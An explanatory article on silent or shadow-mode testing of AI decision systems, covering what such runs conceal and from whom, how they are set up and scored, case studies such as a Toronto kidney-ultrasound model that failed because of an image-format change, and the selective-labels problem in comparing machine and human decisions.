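# Silent-Mode Testing of AI Decision Systems and Who Should Be Told

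## What a silent run is and what it hides from whom

A silent run is a period in which an AI system processes live cases and logs what it would have advised or done, while people keep deciding those cases as before. Organisations use silent runs to judge a system before they let it advise anyone or act on its own. The practice is common in medicine, driving, public services and business software. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists silent trial, silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation as names for the practice in medicine. Engineers tend to call it shadow mode or shadow deployment.

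In June and July 2024, seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran a commercial AI program on 13,802 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. The program checked each image for up to 124 findings, such as a lung mass. Its results went to a log that no clinician could see, and the radiologists wrote their reports as usual. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) describe the run in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. They wanted to choose which findings should move an X-ray up the reporting queue once the program went into live use, meaning operation in which a system's output reaches a decision-maker or takes effect by itself. In live use the program would set the priority of each X-ray under a small grant of autonomy, meaning permission for a system's output to take effect without a person approving each case.

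Four conditions together make a run silent:

1. The cases are live, so somebody is deciding them for real.
2. The system works in real time, on the information available at that moment, and cannot profit from anything that comes to light later.
3. A log keeps each output, so that somebody can score it afterwards.
4. The output has no effect.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that clearly meets all four conditions. The model predicted each child's length of stay on admission, for 1,052 admissions over six months, and the predictions were stored where clinicians could not see them. The real-time condition is flexible. The definition in the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, which introduces an international group working on standards for these trials,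 allows "live or near-live data". *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a looser case, in which a model produced a single list, in September 2022, of 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year. The existing process continued to decide who received rental assistance, and 22 of the 100 used homelessness services over the following twelve months. A single list is much further from real time than scoring X-rays as they arrive, but it still serves the condition's purpose because the predictions came before the events.

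### The output, the test and its purpose

"Silent" describes the output, and none of the four conditions concerns what anyone knows about the test. An organisation that runs a silent test can also withhold that the test is happening and the reason for it.

Withholding the output from the decision-maker (the doctor, driver, caseworker or judge who decides the case) keeps their judgement independent of it. A radiologist who has seen the machine's score may follow it, and then nobody can compare her judgement with the machine's. This does not justify hiding the test itself, because a radiologist who knows that software is running but cannot see its score cannot copy it. When Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model on infants' kidney ultrasounds, the clinicians discussed the tool in team meetings but could not see its predictions. Hiding a test's existence needs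 a separate argument, for instance that people work differently when they know they are being compared with a machine. A silent run is a concealed test if the organisation keeps its existence from the decision-makers, from the people whose cases they decide, or from both.

A test's purpose can stay hidden even when everyone knows the test is happening. Suppose a hospital tells its radiologists that new software is running in the background to check the data feed, but the board wants to learn whether the software could report normal X-rays without a radiologist. The radiologists know why they cannot see the scores, but they do not know the board's aim, which matters most to them. It is harder to find a scientific reason for hiding the purpose than for hiding the scores.

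| Who | The output | The existence of the test | Its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | Cannot see it while the run lasts | May know, or may work beside a system that nobody has mentioned | May hear of a technical check when the real question is whether to automate their task |
| Affected people (those whose cases and data the system processes) | Do not see it | May not know unless the organisation tells them | May learn that an AI is on trial without learning what the trial could lead to |
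| Managers | May see totals but no single cases | May not know of a run that a supplier or a technical team has set up | May know less than the supplier or the board about the next step |
| The public | Sees published totals at most | Learns of it only if somebody publishes | May read the results without learning which decision they served |

### Neighbouring kinds of test

A test on past records takes fewer resources than a silent run and usually comes first. Developers run the model on old cases whose outcomes they know and count its errors. But somebody has already selected and cleaned the data, which can make a model look better than it is in ways that are hard to notice. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for putting models into hospital records, gives an example. A team may have excluded some past patients from its data because of a fact that emerged only after the moment of prediction.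 Nobody can make that exclusion in real time, so the model has to handle kinds of patients that were missing from the data. A silent run can expose this mistake, according to *DEPLOYR*, and it also tests whether the data feeds connect properly.

Several other tests use live cases and let the output take effect. In a limited release, which engineers call a canary release, the new system handles a small share of cases, and the share grows if the results are good. An A/B test divides cases between two versions of a service and compares the results. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) discusses both alongside shadow deployment, in which the system logs its outputs on live traffic but does not serve them. *AI Application Operations* (2026) includes A/B tests of models against human decision-makers. These are not silent runs, because some people receive the machine's decision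 and others a person's. In a supervised pilot, staff see the output and may accept or reject it, which introduces the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. A hospital can also put an AI system into full live use, with doctors reading its advice, and not tell the patients. The system is then hidden from patients, but the run is not silent, because the output may change what happens to them.

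"Shadow AI" means staff using AI tools that their employer has not approved, and is unrelated to shadow mode. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian organisations in communications, energy and water, and only one organisation reported no such use. Shadow AI is nearly the opposite of a silent run, because the staff know about it, the management may not, and the output goes straight into the work.

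The no-effect condition is harder to meet when somebody reads the output, as happens in most silent runs. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) summarises a four-phase plan for hospital AI in which the implementation team watches the silent predictions while clinicians and patients cannot. The interviews in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* suggest that comparing AI results with radiologists' written reports after the fact is also fairly common. Reading the output changes nothing by itself, but a supervisor might find a case where the AI flagged a tumour and the radiologist reported a clear lung. If the supervisor recalls the patient, the output has altered a case. If the supervisor marks down the radiologist, the output has altered her standing and probably the way she will read later images. Either way, the run is no longer silent.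 The condition should therefore be that the output must not influence any case in the run or the treatment of anyone who decides those cases. It may influence the design of the system, which is the purpose of the run. In Manchester the team anonymised the results before analysing them, which made it hard for a reader to act on any single one.

An output shown only after a decision is final doesn't affect that decision, provided the decision can't be changed (a radiologist can usually amend a report). But it can affect later ones. A doctor who sees every evening where the system's outputs differed from her decisions will start to anticipate them. Within a few weeks, the log will contain decisions influenced by the system, so the run as a whole isn't silent. Withholding the outputs until the run ends prevents this.

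### Between past data and live use

Published schemes for testing AI agree fairly well on the order of the stages. *Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery* has three levels of evidence: studies on past data, silent deployment, and systems in use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* has six stages and puts the silent run third, after tests on data from other places and periods and before early studies with clinicians, a randomised trial and continued surveillance. For programs that control communication networks, Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, places shadow mode after simulator tests and before a limited release that can be reversed. However, Anbil and Khot's four-phase plan spreads silent running over two phases, with silent predictions in the first and hidden background running in the second,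 and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the medical literature, finds that silent evaluation still has no standard method. In the *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), engineers may follow a shadow deployment with a gradual release or switch the whole service over at once.

Organisations want the silent stage because it offers real conditions at low risk. In the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), Melissa McCradden, the bioethicist who leads the project, explains that a hospital can try a tool on its own system and data before the tool affects operations at scale. Many tools will fail at this stage, which McCradden has called the "algorithm graveyard". Few reach routine use in any case. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) puts the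 share of AI studies in Britain's National Health Service that reach routine deployment below 6%. It is easier to drop a bad model before doctors have come to rely on it. Another motive is less scientific. *AI Application Operations* lists building trust as one aim of a shadow deployment, and an organisation that runs a test to build trust already has some preference about the result.

The terms "shadow release" and "canary release" come from software engineering, where the system that keeps making the decisions is often just the old version of the program. In vehicles, the best-known example is Tesla's shadow mode, in which software works out what it would do while a person drives. Medicine used the method long before it had a name for it. In 1971, researchers at a surgical unit in Leeds entered the symptoms of 304 patients with acute abdominal pain into a computer as the cases came in,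 and kept its diagnoses from the surgeons to avoid influencing them. By 2020, hospital researchers in Boston were calling the practice "shadow inference", and Lu, Strout and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview and Case Study of the Clinical AI Model Development*, made it the next phase after development for some of their projects. McCradden credits Anna Goldenberg, a computer scientist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, with first publicising the importance of silent trials. The Leeds study comes close to being an equivalent from traditional research, although McCradden has said that no real one exists.

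### Measures and research-ethics terms

Scoring a silent run requires a reference outcome, the later fact or expert verdict that counts as the right answer. The two main measures are sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that are flagged by the system, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that are not flagged, or true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives.

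With the 32 findings that the Manchester clinicians finally chose, the program flagged 1,229 of 1,282 X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer, a sensitivity of 95.87%. It did not flag 10,809 of an estimated 13,664 X-rays without cancer, a specificity of 79.11%. Only the specificity came from the silent run. Two months was too short to find out who had cancer, so Bramley and colleagues measured sensitivity on older, confirmed cases and assumed that 1% of the new X-rays showed a detectable cancer. Assuming any rate between 0.5% and 2% instead would have changed the specificity by less than one percentage point. Because cancer is so rare among these patients, these figures imply about 23 flagged X-rays for each cancer found.

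Sensitivity trades off against specificity. Using 41 findings instead of 32 raised sensitivity to 97.27% but lowered specificity to 62.68%. When a model gives each case a score, the balance between the two depends on the cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all cut-offs in one number. It equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case with the condition above a randomly chosen case without it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Because a clinic must use a single cut-off, Kwong and colleagues also fixed one in advance, aiming for 90% sensitivity, and reported the model's performance at that cut-off.

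The remaining terms come from research ethics. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews a study before it starts and can refuse it or demand changes. Consent is permission from an informed person who is free to refuse. Notice is weaker, because the organisation tells people that it is testing a system but does not ask their permission. People who receive honest notice know about the test, and its purpose if the notice states it, but still cannot see the output. A waiver of consent is an ethics committee's decision that a study may go ahead without asking the participants, with or without notice to them. A project can also fall outside this system if it counts as a service evaluation, an organisation's review of its own service, which the rules do not class as research. The Manchester run was treated as a service evaluation and needed no formal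 ethical approval. Bramley and colleagues thought it unnecessary to involve patients in the design or conduct of the study, since the program had no direct effect on them.

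## How a silent run is set up and what it measures

### Connecting the model to live data

A team begins a silent run by connecting the model to the organisation's live data, which rarely match the data developers used to build it. *DEPLOYR* describes silent runs of twelve models at Stanford Health Care in California over five weeks in early 2023. When a doctor signed an order for a blood test, each model predicted whether the result would be abnormal. The researchers had trained the models on a processed copy of the patient records kept for research, but during the run the software had to fetch the same items from the hospital's working database. If someone matches an item in one source to the wrong item in the other, the model receives a wrong or empty field and may still produce a confident prediction.

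All twelve models ranked live cases less accurately than past ones, with AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 lower. The researchers suggested three possible causes: imperfect matching, data items that looked available in the warehouse but did not arrive in time, and dataset drift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. The models also did better on patients with more complete records.

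Doctors' notes are a particular problem because a note that is complete in the archive may be half written when the model runs. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* gives this as a reason for live testing. The system it describes predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses a language model to weigh other diagnoses and so reduce the false alarms of an earlier program. Its developers ran it silently in two emergency departments in San Diego, on data the software collected every hour.

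A single field in past records can also contain hindsight, as can the choice of patients. The London length-of-stay model used information from the first day of each admission. The hospital's records did not show when each diagnosis code was entered. The researchers assumed that the codes were known on the first day because most patients arrive with a diagnosis from the referring doctor. If staff added some codes later, the test on past records gave the model information that it could not have in live use, and a silent run would show a fall in accuracy.

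Data may arrive late or in the wrong order, especially from bedside monitors. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for a silent run in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto. To check the connection, the team replayed old signals through the new software and compared its results with those of an existing program. They also planned to log every system failure during the run, since a model that is down for an hour can miss an emergency.

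The volume of cases in a silent run also matters, because a run on a few cases a day would miss faults that appear only under heavy use. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool at 15 clinics in Nairobi that used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to check clinicians' records for mistakes. The tool had tested well before launch, but when many clinicians used it at once, its answers came too slowly to be useful. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average wait below three seconds.

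Some cases never get a prediction. The software may fail to find an eligible patient, the image may be unavailable, or the job may crash. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for running silent trials in pathology that logs each of these events, so a hospital can measure the share of eligible cases the model scored and the time it took. Without that measurement, a high accuracy figure may describe only the easy cases.

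### Freezing the model and fixing the test

The team then freezes the model so that every result in the log comes from the same version. If accuracy falls from one month to the next, the cause must be in the patients, their care or the data. The pathology program stores the model's name and version with each job, and uses them with the slide's identity to avoid scoring the same slide twice.

For a language model, the version includes the prompt, the written instructions that accompany each case. The Nairobi clinics changed the prompt to control how often the tool raised an alert. They made their final improvements during an introductory month, and the main evaluation covered the next seven weeks. A team that keeps adjusting the prompt throughout a run gets results for a series of slightly different systems, with perhaps only a few cases for the last one.

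The team should also fix the cut-off and the criteria for success before it sees any live results. Otherwise it can choose a cut-off that happens to suit those cases but will probably do worse on the next ones. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Its model looks at a slide of lung cancer and predicts whether the tumour has a mutation in EGFR, a gene that affects the choice of drug. Hospitals often use a rapid laboratory test for this, but the test uses up tissue that they need for full genetic sequencing. The researchers proposed skipping the rapid test when the model's score was very low or very high, and running it only when the score fell in between.

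The researchers chose the two cut-offs using earlier cases. The workflow's positive results and its negative results each had to be correct at least as often as those of the rapid test alone, within a statistical margin. Three pairs of cut-offs met this standard. The most cautious pair would have avoided 25% of the rapid tests and the least cautious 43%. In the earlier cases, the model was much weaker on tumours that had spread (AUROC 0.760) than on samples from the original tumour (0.896), so the researchers limited the silent run to original tumours. The AUROC in the run was 0.890, which suggests that a fall between past and live data, though common, is not inevitable.

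### Hiding the outputs and collecting the outcomes

Teams hide the outputs in different ways. In the Toronto kidney trial, a separate research team recorded them. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes an Amsterdam hospital where the software scores all of the day's cardiology outpatients each morning and stores the results in the patient record system, where researchers can reach them. This makes it easier to switch to live use later, but keeping the scores hidden depends on access settings. A team using this setup should check who has opened the scores, because a leak would affect the doctors' decisions and the outcomes used to judge the model.

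The intensive care plan needed clinicians to look at the predictions because nobody had a reliable record of which children were deteriorating. Tonekaboni and colleagues had trained their model to predict cardiac arrest as a proxy for deterioration. But some apparent false alarms might be children whom staff had treated in time, and the records would not show this. The researchers therefore planned to recruit medical trainees who worked in the unit but would not be responsible for patients while taking part. Each trainee would scan a code at a child's bedside and estimate the child's risk before seeing the model's estimate, then give a second estimate. The first serves as a reference outcome that the model has not influenced, and the difference between the trainee's two estimates shows how much the prediction sways people.

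Most runs use a later fact as the reference outcome, and the wait for it varies greatly. At Stanford, a program searched the records at regular intervals and attached each blood result to its prediction. In the lung cancer trial, sequencing took two to three weeks. The Amsterdam model predicts hospital admission or death within two years, so nobody could fully score even a short run until two years after it ended. Some outcomes are never available, either because nobody records them or because they can be seen only where the human decision allowed them to occur, a problem called selective labels.

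Once the outcomes are known, the team compares the model's performance across groups of patients, since a good average can hide a group for which the model fails. The right groups depend on the setting. The intensive care plan included comparisons by the patient's first language, and the kidney trial included comparisons by the make of ultrasound machine. Every group needs enough cases of the condition, which is often the hardest requirement to meet.

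Finally, somebody has to decide whether to revise the model, repeat the run, stop, or go on to a test in which people see the output. *DEPLOYR* recommends basing the final decision on the results of the silent run rather than on those from past data. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) accepts a silent run as a test of speed, missing data, coverage and performance, but requires a separate comparison to show that patients benefit. Deciding beforehand who will act on bad results also helps. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that monitoring was easier to act on where a hospital had already set up a way to correct problems.

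### The Toronto kidney trial

The best-documented failure in a silent run happened at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto in 2020. Some infants have a swollen kidney because urine does not drain properly. In many the swelling goes away, but others have an obstruction and need surgery. To tell these groups apart, doctors repeat ultrasound scans for years and sometimes use tests that involve radiation and a catheter. Kwong and colleagues wanted a model that could do this from an early scan.

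The researchers built the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and tested it on a random fifth of them. The first silent run, from August to December 2020, added 523 scans from 150 patients. The table shows the results. Rows three to seven show attempts to repair the model, all measured on the scans from the first run.

| Model | Test data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
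| Original | Held-out past scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent run | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With age and side of the kidney added | First silent run | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with age set to zero | First silent run | 0.57 | 100% | 0.5% |
| The same, with side set to zero | First silent run | 0.54 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Image format corrected, with age and side | First silent run | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
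| Image format corrected, image only | First silent run | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained, with age and side | Second silent run | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |
| Retrained, image only | Second silent run | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first run, the model called every kidney obstructed, including the 387 that were not. A team that looked only at sensitivity would have seen a perfect score, because the model flagged all 136 obstructed kidneys. The AUROC was 0.50 with no statistical spread, which suggests that the model gave nearly every scan the same score. In live use, this could have led to unnecessary tests or operations for many infants.

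Kwong and colleagues found several differences between the old and new data. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% instead of 36%). Both differences were statistically significant, and either could plausibly have made the model less accurate, so the researchers added each patient's age and the side of the kidney as inputs. This hardly helped, and setting either input to zero helped only a little more. The model still classified nearly every kidney as obstructed.

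The main cause was the image format. The original scans were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which discard none. Applying the same cropping and brightness steps to the new images did not remove the difference. When the researchers also saved the processed images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.85. No test on the original collection could have found this fault, because the held-out scans were also JPEGs.

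The 0.85 came from the same scans the researchers had used to find the fault, so they needed new cases to confirm it. They added the scans from the first run to the training data, retrained the model and tested it in a second silent run on 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUROC of 0.91 was therefore measured on a different model from the one that failed, and some of the improvement may come from the extra training data. The version that used only the image did just as well as the one that also used age and side.

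The recovery was also less complete than it looks from the AUROC alone. The model ranked cases as well as it had at first, but its cut-off gave a different balance of sensitivity and specificity. In the second run it caught 97% of obstructed kidneys, more than the intended 90%, but specificity was 54%, well below the 69% on past data. Only 75 of the 711 scans showed an obstructed kidney, so these rates imply about 73 correct alarms and 293 false ones, which means about four out of five flagged kidneys were not obstructed.

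The silent run was large enough to reveal that the model's performance had collapsed, but too small to show that it worked equally well for every group. Sensitivity was at least 95% for both sexes, each side, three makes of machine and every postal area where it could be calculated. But the second run included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls, and finding all six is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 54%. The 100% sensitivity for children with swelling on both sides is based on a single scan. Kwong and colleagues also wrote that specificity was above 50% in every group, but their figure for swelling on the left is 48%.

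Another weakness is that the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, and the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. Keeping the predictions from the surgeons prevented the model from influencing those decisions, but a model that matches surgeons' decisions will also match the mistaken ones, which this measure counts as correct.

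The researchers gave patients and families a questionnaire about AI after clinic visits, and 44 replied. For 34 of them (77%), the most important thing was to know whether the child would need surgery, which the model was meant to predict. About two thirds (68%) supported the use of AI in their care. Those who did not were worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt that they knew too little about it. The sample is small and nobody had validated the questionnaire. The questions were also about AI as a part of care, and people who would welcome an AI's advice might still have views about an unannounced test on their child's scans. Few teams have asked patients anything during a silent run, and this one planned better explanations for families because of the answers.

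### Two other designs

The London length-of-stay model sorted admissions into short stays of one to three days and long stays of four days or more. The reference outcome was the date the child went home. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports an accuracy of 0.88 on past data and 0.776 over the six-month silent run, though its discussion section gives the second figure as 0.766. It calls the silent-run results consistent with the earlier test, which understates a fall of about ten percentage points.

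A different mix of patients may explain part of the fall in accuracy. The published rates imply that about 39% of admissions during the run were short, compared with 27% in the earlier test. This alone would lower accuracy by only a point or two. The model also became worse at recognising both kinds of stay, identifying 70% of short stays instead of 79%, and 82% of long stays instead of 91%. It was still useful, since calling every stay long would have been right only about 61% of the time. The late diagnosis codes discussed above could explain some of the fall, but the study did not test this.

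The same study reports that a language model trained on medical text did better than six clinicians who reviewed 50 past cases. The accuracy given above is for a different, simpler model. The main silent-run figures compare predictions with what happened, so they don't show whether the hospital's own staff would have predicted better.

In Nairobi, the silent run provided a comparison group. The clinic company, Penda Health, randomly assigned about half of its clinicians to receive the tool's advice, and the tool ran silently for the others. A red alert meant a serious safety concern. Korom and colleagues could therefore calculate, for both groups, the share of visits in which the tool's last alert on some part of the record was still red.

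This exposed a fault that a silent run alone could not have found. After the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts ended only slightly fewer visits in red than those who did not. Reviewers at Penda judged the red alerts to be mostly sound and concluded that clinicians were often ignoring them. The company then coached clinicians who had the tool and gave them their own figures, and the share of their visits ending in red fell substantially. This measure shows whether clinicians ended up agreeing with the tool, not whether they were right, so independent doctors also rated a sample of visits. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the result, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

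### What published silent runs report

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, is the first broad survey of the practice. Its authors searched three databases for work from 2015 to 2025, found 891 articles and judged that 75 described a silent evaluation. Campanella and colleagues note that the 75 studies came from 16 countries and that only one, their own lung cancer trial, tested a model on standard stained pathology slides.

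Almost all the studies reported technical measures, such as AUROC and the share of positive predictions that were correct. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians at the site had established about the patient, and these checks varied widely in thoroughness. This is a serious gap, because a team can calculate an AUROC from codes in a database without anyone confirming that the codes are right. The reviewers also found relatively little about how people would use the system or whether anyone had consulted patients and staff. The studies are hard to compare because they differed so much in their terms, their reasons for running silently and how they described what they did.

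Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, was blunter in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). She said some trials used measures with no clinical value and others did the bare minimum. The published record may also be too favourable. If as many models fail at the silent stage as McCradden suggests, 75 studies in a decade probably leave out many failed runs that nobody wrote up.

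McCradden's group, CANAIRI, wants to replace the narrow technical exercise with what it calls a translational trial. According to the University of Adelaide, this would also examine how people work with the tool, what it costs, its environmental effects, legal and ethical issues, and whether the community accepts it. McCradden and colleagues would also check fairness locally and involve patients. The group is working with the Aboriginal Health Unit of a hospital network in Adelaide so that communities most affected by AI can influence the standards.

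These aims respond to the gaps in the review, but they make it harder to keep a trial silent. Studying how doctors use a prediction requires showing it to some of them, and the use of trainees in the intensive care plan is one of the few worked-out solutions. A wider trial would also cost more. The computing for Stanford's five-week run cost less than $300, but the staff needed to build and maintain the connections were a much larger commitment. Interviews, fairness checks and economic studies would add to it. McCradden would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool. In February 2026, however, Adelaide University said that no formal guidelines for conducting them existed and that CANAIRI was still developing its own. The group does not appear to have published them since.

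## Comparing the machine's decisions with the human ones

### Agreement and accuracy

At the end of a silent run, the log holds the machine's decision and the human decision for each case. The quickest comparison is to count how often the two match. A team can calculate this rate of agreement on the day the run ends because, unlike accuracy (the share of decisions that were right), it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

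Suppose 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a tumour. A radiologist finds 40 of the tumours and raises no false alarms. One program makes exactly the same decisions, so its agreement with her is 100% and it misses the same ten tumours. A second program finds the same 40 tumours and eight more, but raises 12 false alarms. It disagrees with her on 20 X-rays, so its agreement is 98%, although it finds 48 of the 50 tumours. A third program never flags anything, and it still agrees with her 96% of the time because tumours are rare.

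Developers often train models on past human decisions, such as the surgeons' choices in the Toronto kidney trial, so a model can copy people's mistakes when those mistakes follow a pattern. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from a defendant's characteristics, Courthouse News reported.

Any difference in accuracy between the person and the machine comes from the cases on which they disagree, because when they make the same choice, they are both right or both wrong. Reviewers with limited time should start with the disagreements, preferably without knowing which decision was the machine's. They also need to review a sample of the agreements, because errors that both make still matter for safety.

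*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares a judge's bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the recommendations of a formula based on age and criminal history. The judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. In 943 cases, which formed one arm of a randomised trial, the judge did not see the formula's recommendation, so the comparison resembles a silent run. The judge's decision matched the formula's recommendation in 70% of these cases. In 195 cases the judge chose a signature bond when the formula recommended cash bail, and in 89 the judge demanded cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond.

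The formula was harsher than the judge, which could have made its decisions better or worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that it would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, largely because it would have demanded cash from more people who would have caused no trouble. To show this, they had to account for missing data, because when the judge demanded cash, nobody could observe how the person would have behaved if released without it.

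### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), a paper on bail and other decisions, gave this gap its name. In an invented example of how the problem affects a silent run, a loan officer considers 1,000 applicants and approves 700, of whom 70 (10%) default. A machine running silently would also have approved 700, including 600 of the applicants the officer approved.

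| | Machine would approve | Machine would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Officer approved | 600 applicants, 42 defaults | 100 applicants, 28 defaults |
| Officer refused | 100 applicants, defaults unknown | 200 applicants, defaults unknown |

The 100 people whom only the machine would have approved never received a loan, so the silent run contains no repayment outcomes for them. If none of them would have defaulted, the machine's 700 approvals would include 42 defaults, a rate of 6%. If all of them would have defaulted, there would be 142 defaults, a rate of 20.3%. The machine has a lower default rate than the officer only if fewer than 28 of the 100 would have defaulted.

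A team could miss this problem if it scored the machine only on approvals with known outcomes. It would find 42 defaults among 600 loans, a rate of 7%, which seems well below the officer's 10%. But both the officer and the machine had approved those 600 people. In live use without the officer, the machine would also lend to 100 people whom only it had approved.

Among the people the officer approved, 28% of those the machine would have refused defaulted, against 7% of the rest, so the machine can evidently identify some bad risks. That gives some reason for optimism about the missing 100. But the officer turned them all down, and may have had good reasons that were never recorded in the file, such as inconsistent answers. Their default rate could be 7%, or far above 28%.

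D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same difficulty as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The cases in which the machine was stricter than the loan officers were easy to check, because the officers had made those loans and the company knew who had repaid. A silent run can therefore measure the defaults of a machine that only adds refusals. If the machine in the example would have approved only the 600 shared applicants, the lender would know that its default rate was 7% and that it would have turned away 72 good borrowers. The difficulty arises when the machine would approve applicants whom a person refused, and a lender that hopes to reach more borrowers wants the machine for exactly those cases.

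### The general bound

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *n* be the number of cases the machine would approve, *m* the number of those that the person refused, and *d* the number of bad outcomes among those the person approved. The machine's rate of bad outcomes then lies between *d*/*n* and (*d* + *m*)/*n*. The width of this range is *m*/*n*, the share of the machine's approvals whose outcomes are unknown because the person refused them. In the example it is 100/700, or about 14 percentage points. Running the test for longer reduces the error that comes from chance, but it does not narrow this range if the person and the machine keep disagreeing at the same rate.

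The default rate also leaves out the error of refusing someone who would have repaid. The applicant bears most of the cost of that error, whereas the lender bears the cost of a default. Let *c* be the cost of a wrongful refusal when a default costs 1. D'Amour shows that when outcomes come from only one live system, the difference in cost per case between the machine and the person can be narrowed only to a range. The width of that range is (1 + *c*) times the share of all cases that the person refused and the machine would approve. If *c* is 1, the width in the lending example is 2 × 0.1, or 0.2 errors per applicant. For 1,000 applicants, the machine might make anywhere from 56 fewer errors than the officer to 144 more.

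The break-even point in the example is 28 defaults whatever the value of *c*, because the officer and the machine approve the same number of people. If they approved different numbers, the machine would be better only if *c* times its extra approvals exceeded (1 + *c*) times its extra defaults. If it made 50 more loans than the officer and had ten more defaults, it would be better only if *c* were above 0.25, meaning that a wrongful refusal is more than a quarter as bad as a default. Someone has to choose *c*, and the lender and the applicants will probably disagree about it.

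### Ways to narrow the gap

The lender could ask experienced loan officers to read the 100 files and judge who would have repaid. This assumes that the reviewers can predict an outcome that never happened, and that they do not share the blind spots of the officer who refused the loans. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) similarly proposes using the decisions that experts make consistently to fill in missing outcomes. But experts can be consistently wrong, and if their opinions stand in for the missing outcomes, the comparison again measures agreement with human judgment rather than accuracy.

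Expert review is perhaps most useful where no other remedy is acceptable. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) applies it to predictions of neurological recovery. Doctors' expectations about a patient influence the treatment, and the treatment can make it impossible to learn whether the patient could have recovered. Assigning such treatment at random to find out would be unethical.

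Statistical adjustment uses outcomes from similar cases instead. If the officer approved other applicants with the same income, debts and payment history, their repayments can stand in for the missing ones. This assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded facts, approval was unrelated to the risk of default. The assumption fails if the officer noticed something that nobody wrote down, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such knowledge makes evaluations misleading. The method also fails for kinds of applicants whom nobody approves, because there are no similar cases with known outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only a range of possible results when the decision-maker may have information that the machine lacks. To get a single figure,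 it assumes that the record captures everything relevant and that every kind of case has some chance of approval.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use the differences between lenient and strict decision-makers in a method they call contraction. Suppose a lenient officer approves 850 of 1,000 applicants and a strict one approves 700 of another 1,000. The team removes the 150 of the lenient officer's loans that the machine ranks as riskiest, which leaves 700 loans, all with known outcomes. If 56 of them default, the team can compare this 8% default rate with the strict officer's rate at the same number of approvals. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also compared judges with an algorithm at equal release rates in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Otherwise a judge could appear to predict better than the machine simply by releasing fewer people.

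Contraction assumes that both officers see similar applicants, which is reasonable if the office assigns cases at random but doubtful if hard cases go to senior staff. It also needs a sufficiently lenient officer. The comparison still leaves out the 150 people whom the lenient officer refused, so the 8% describes a machine choosing among applicants who have already passed a lenient human check, not one working alone.

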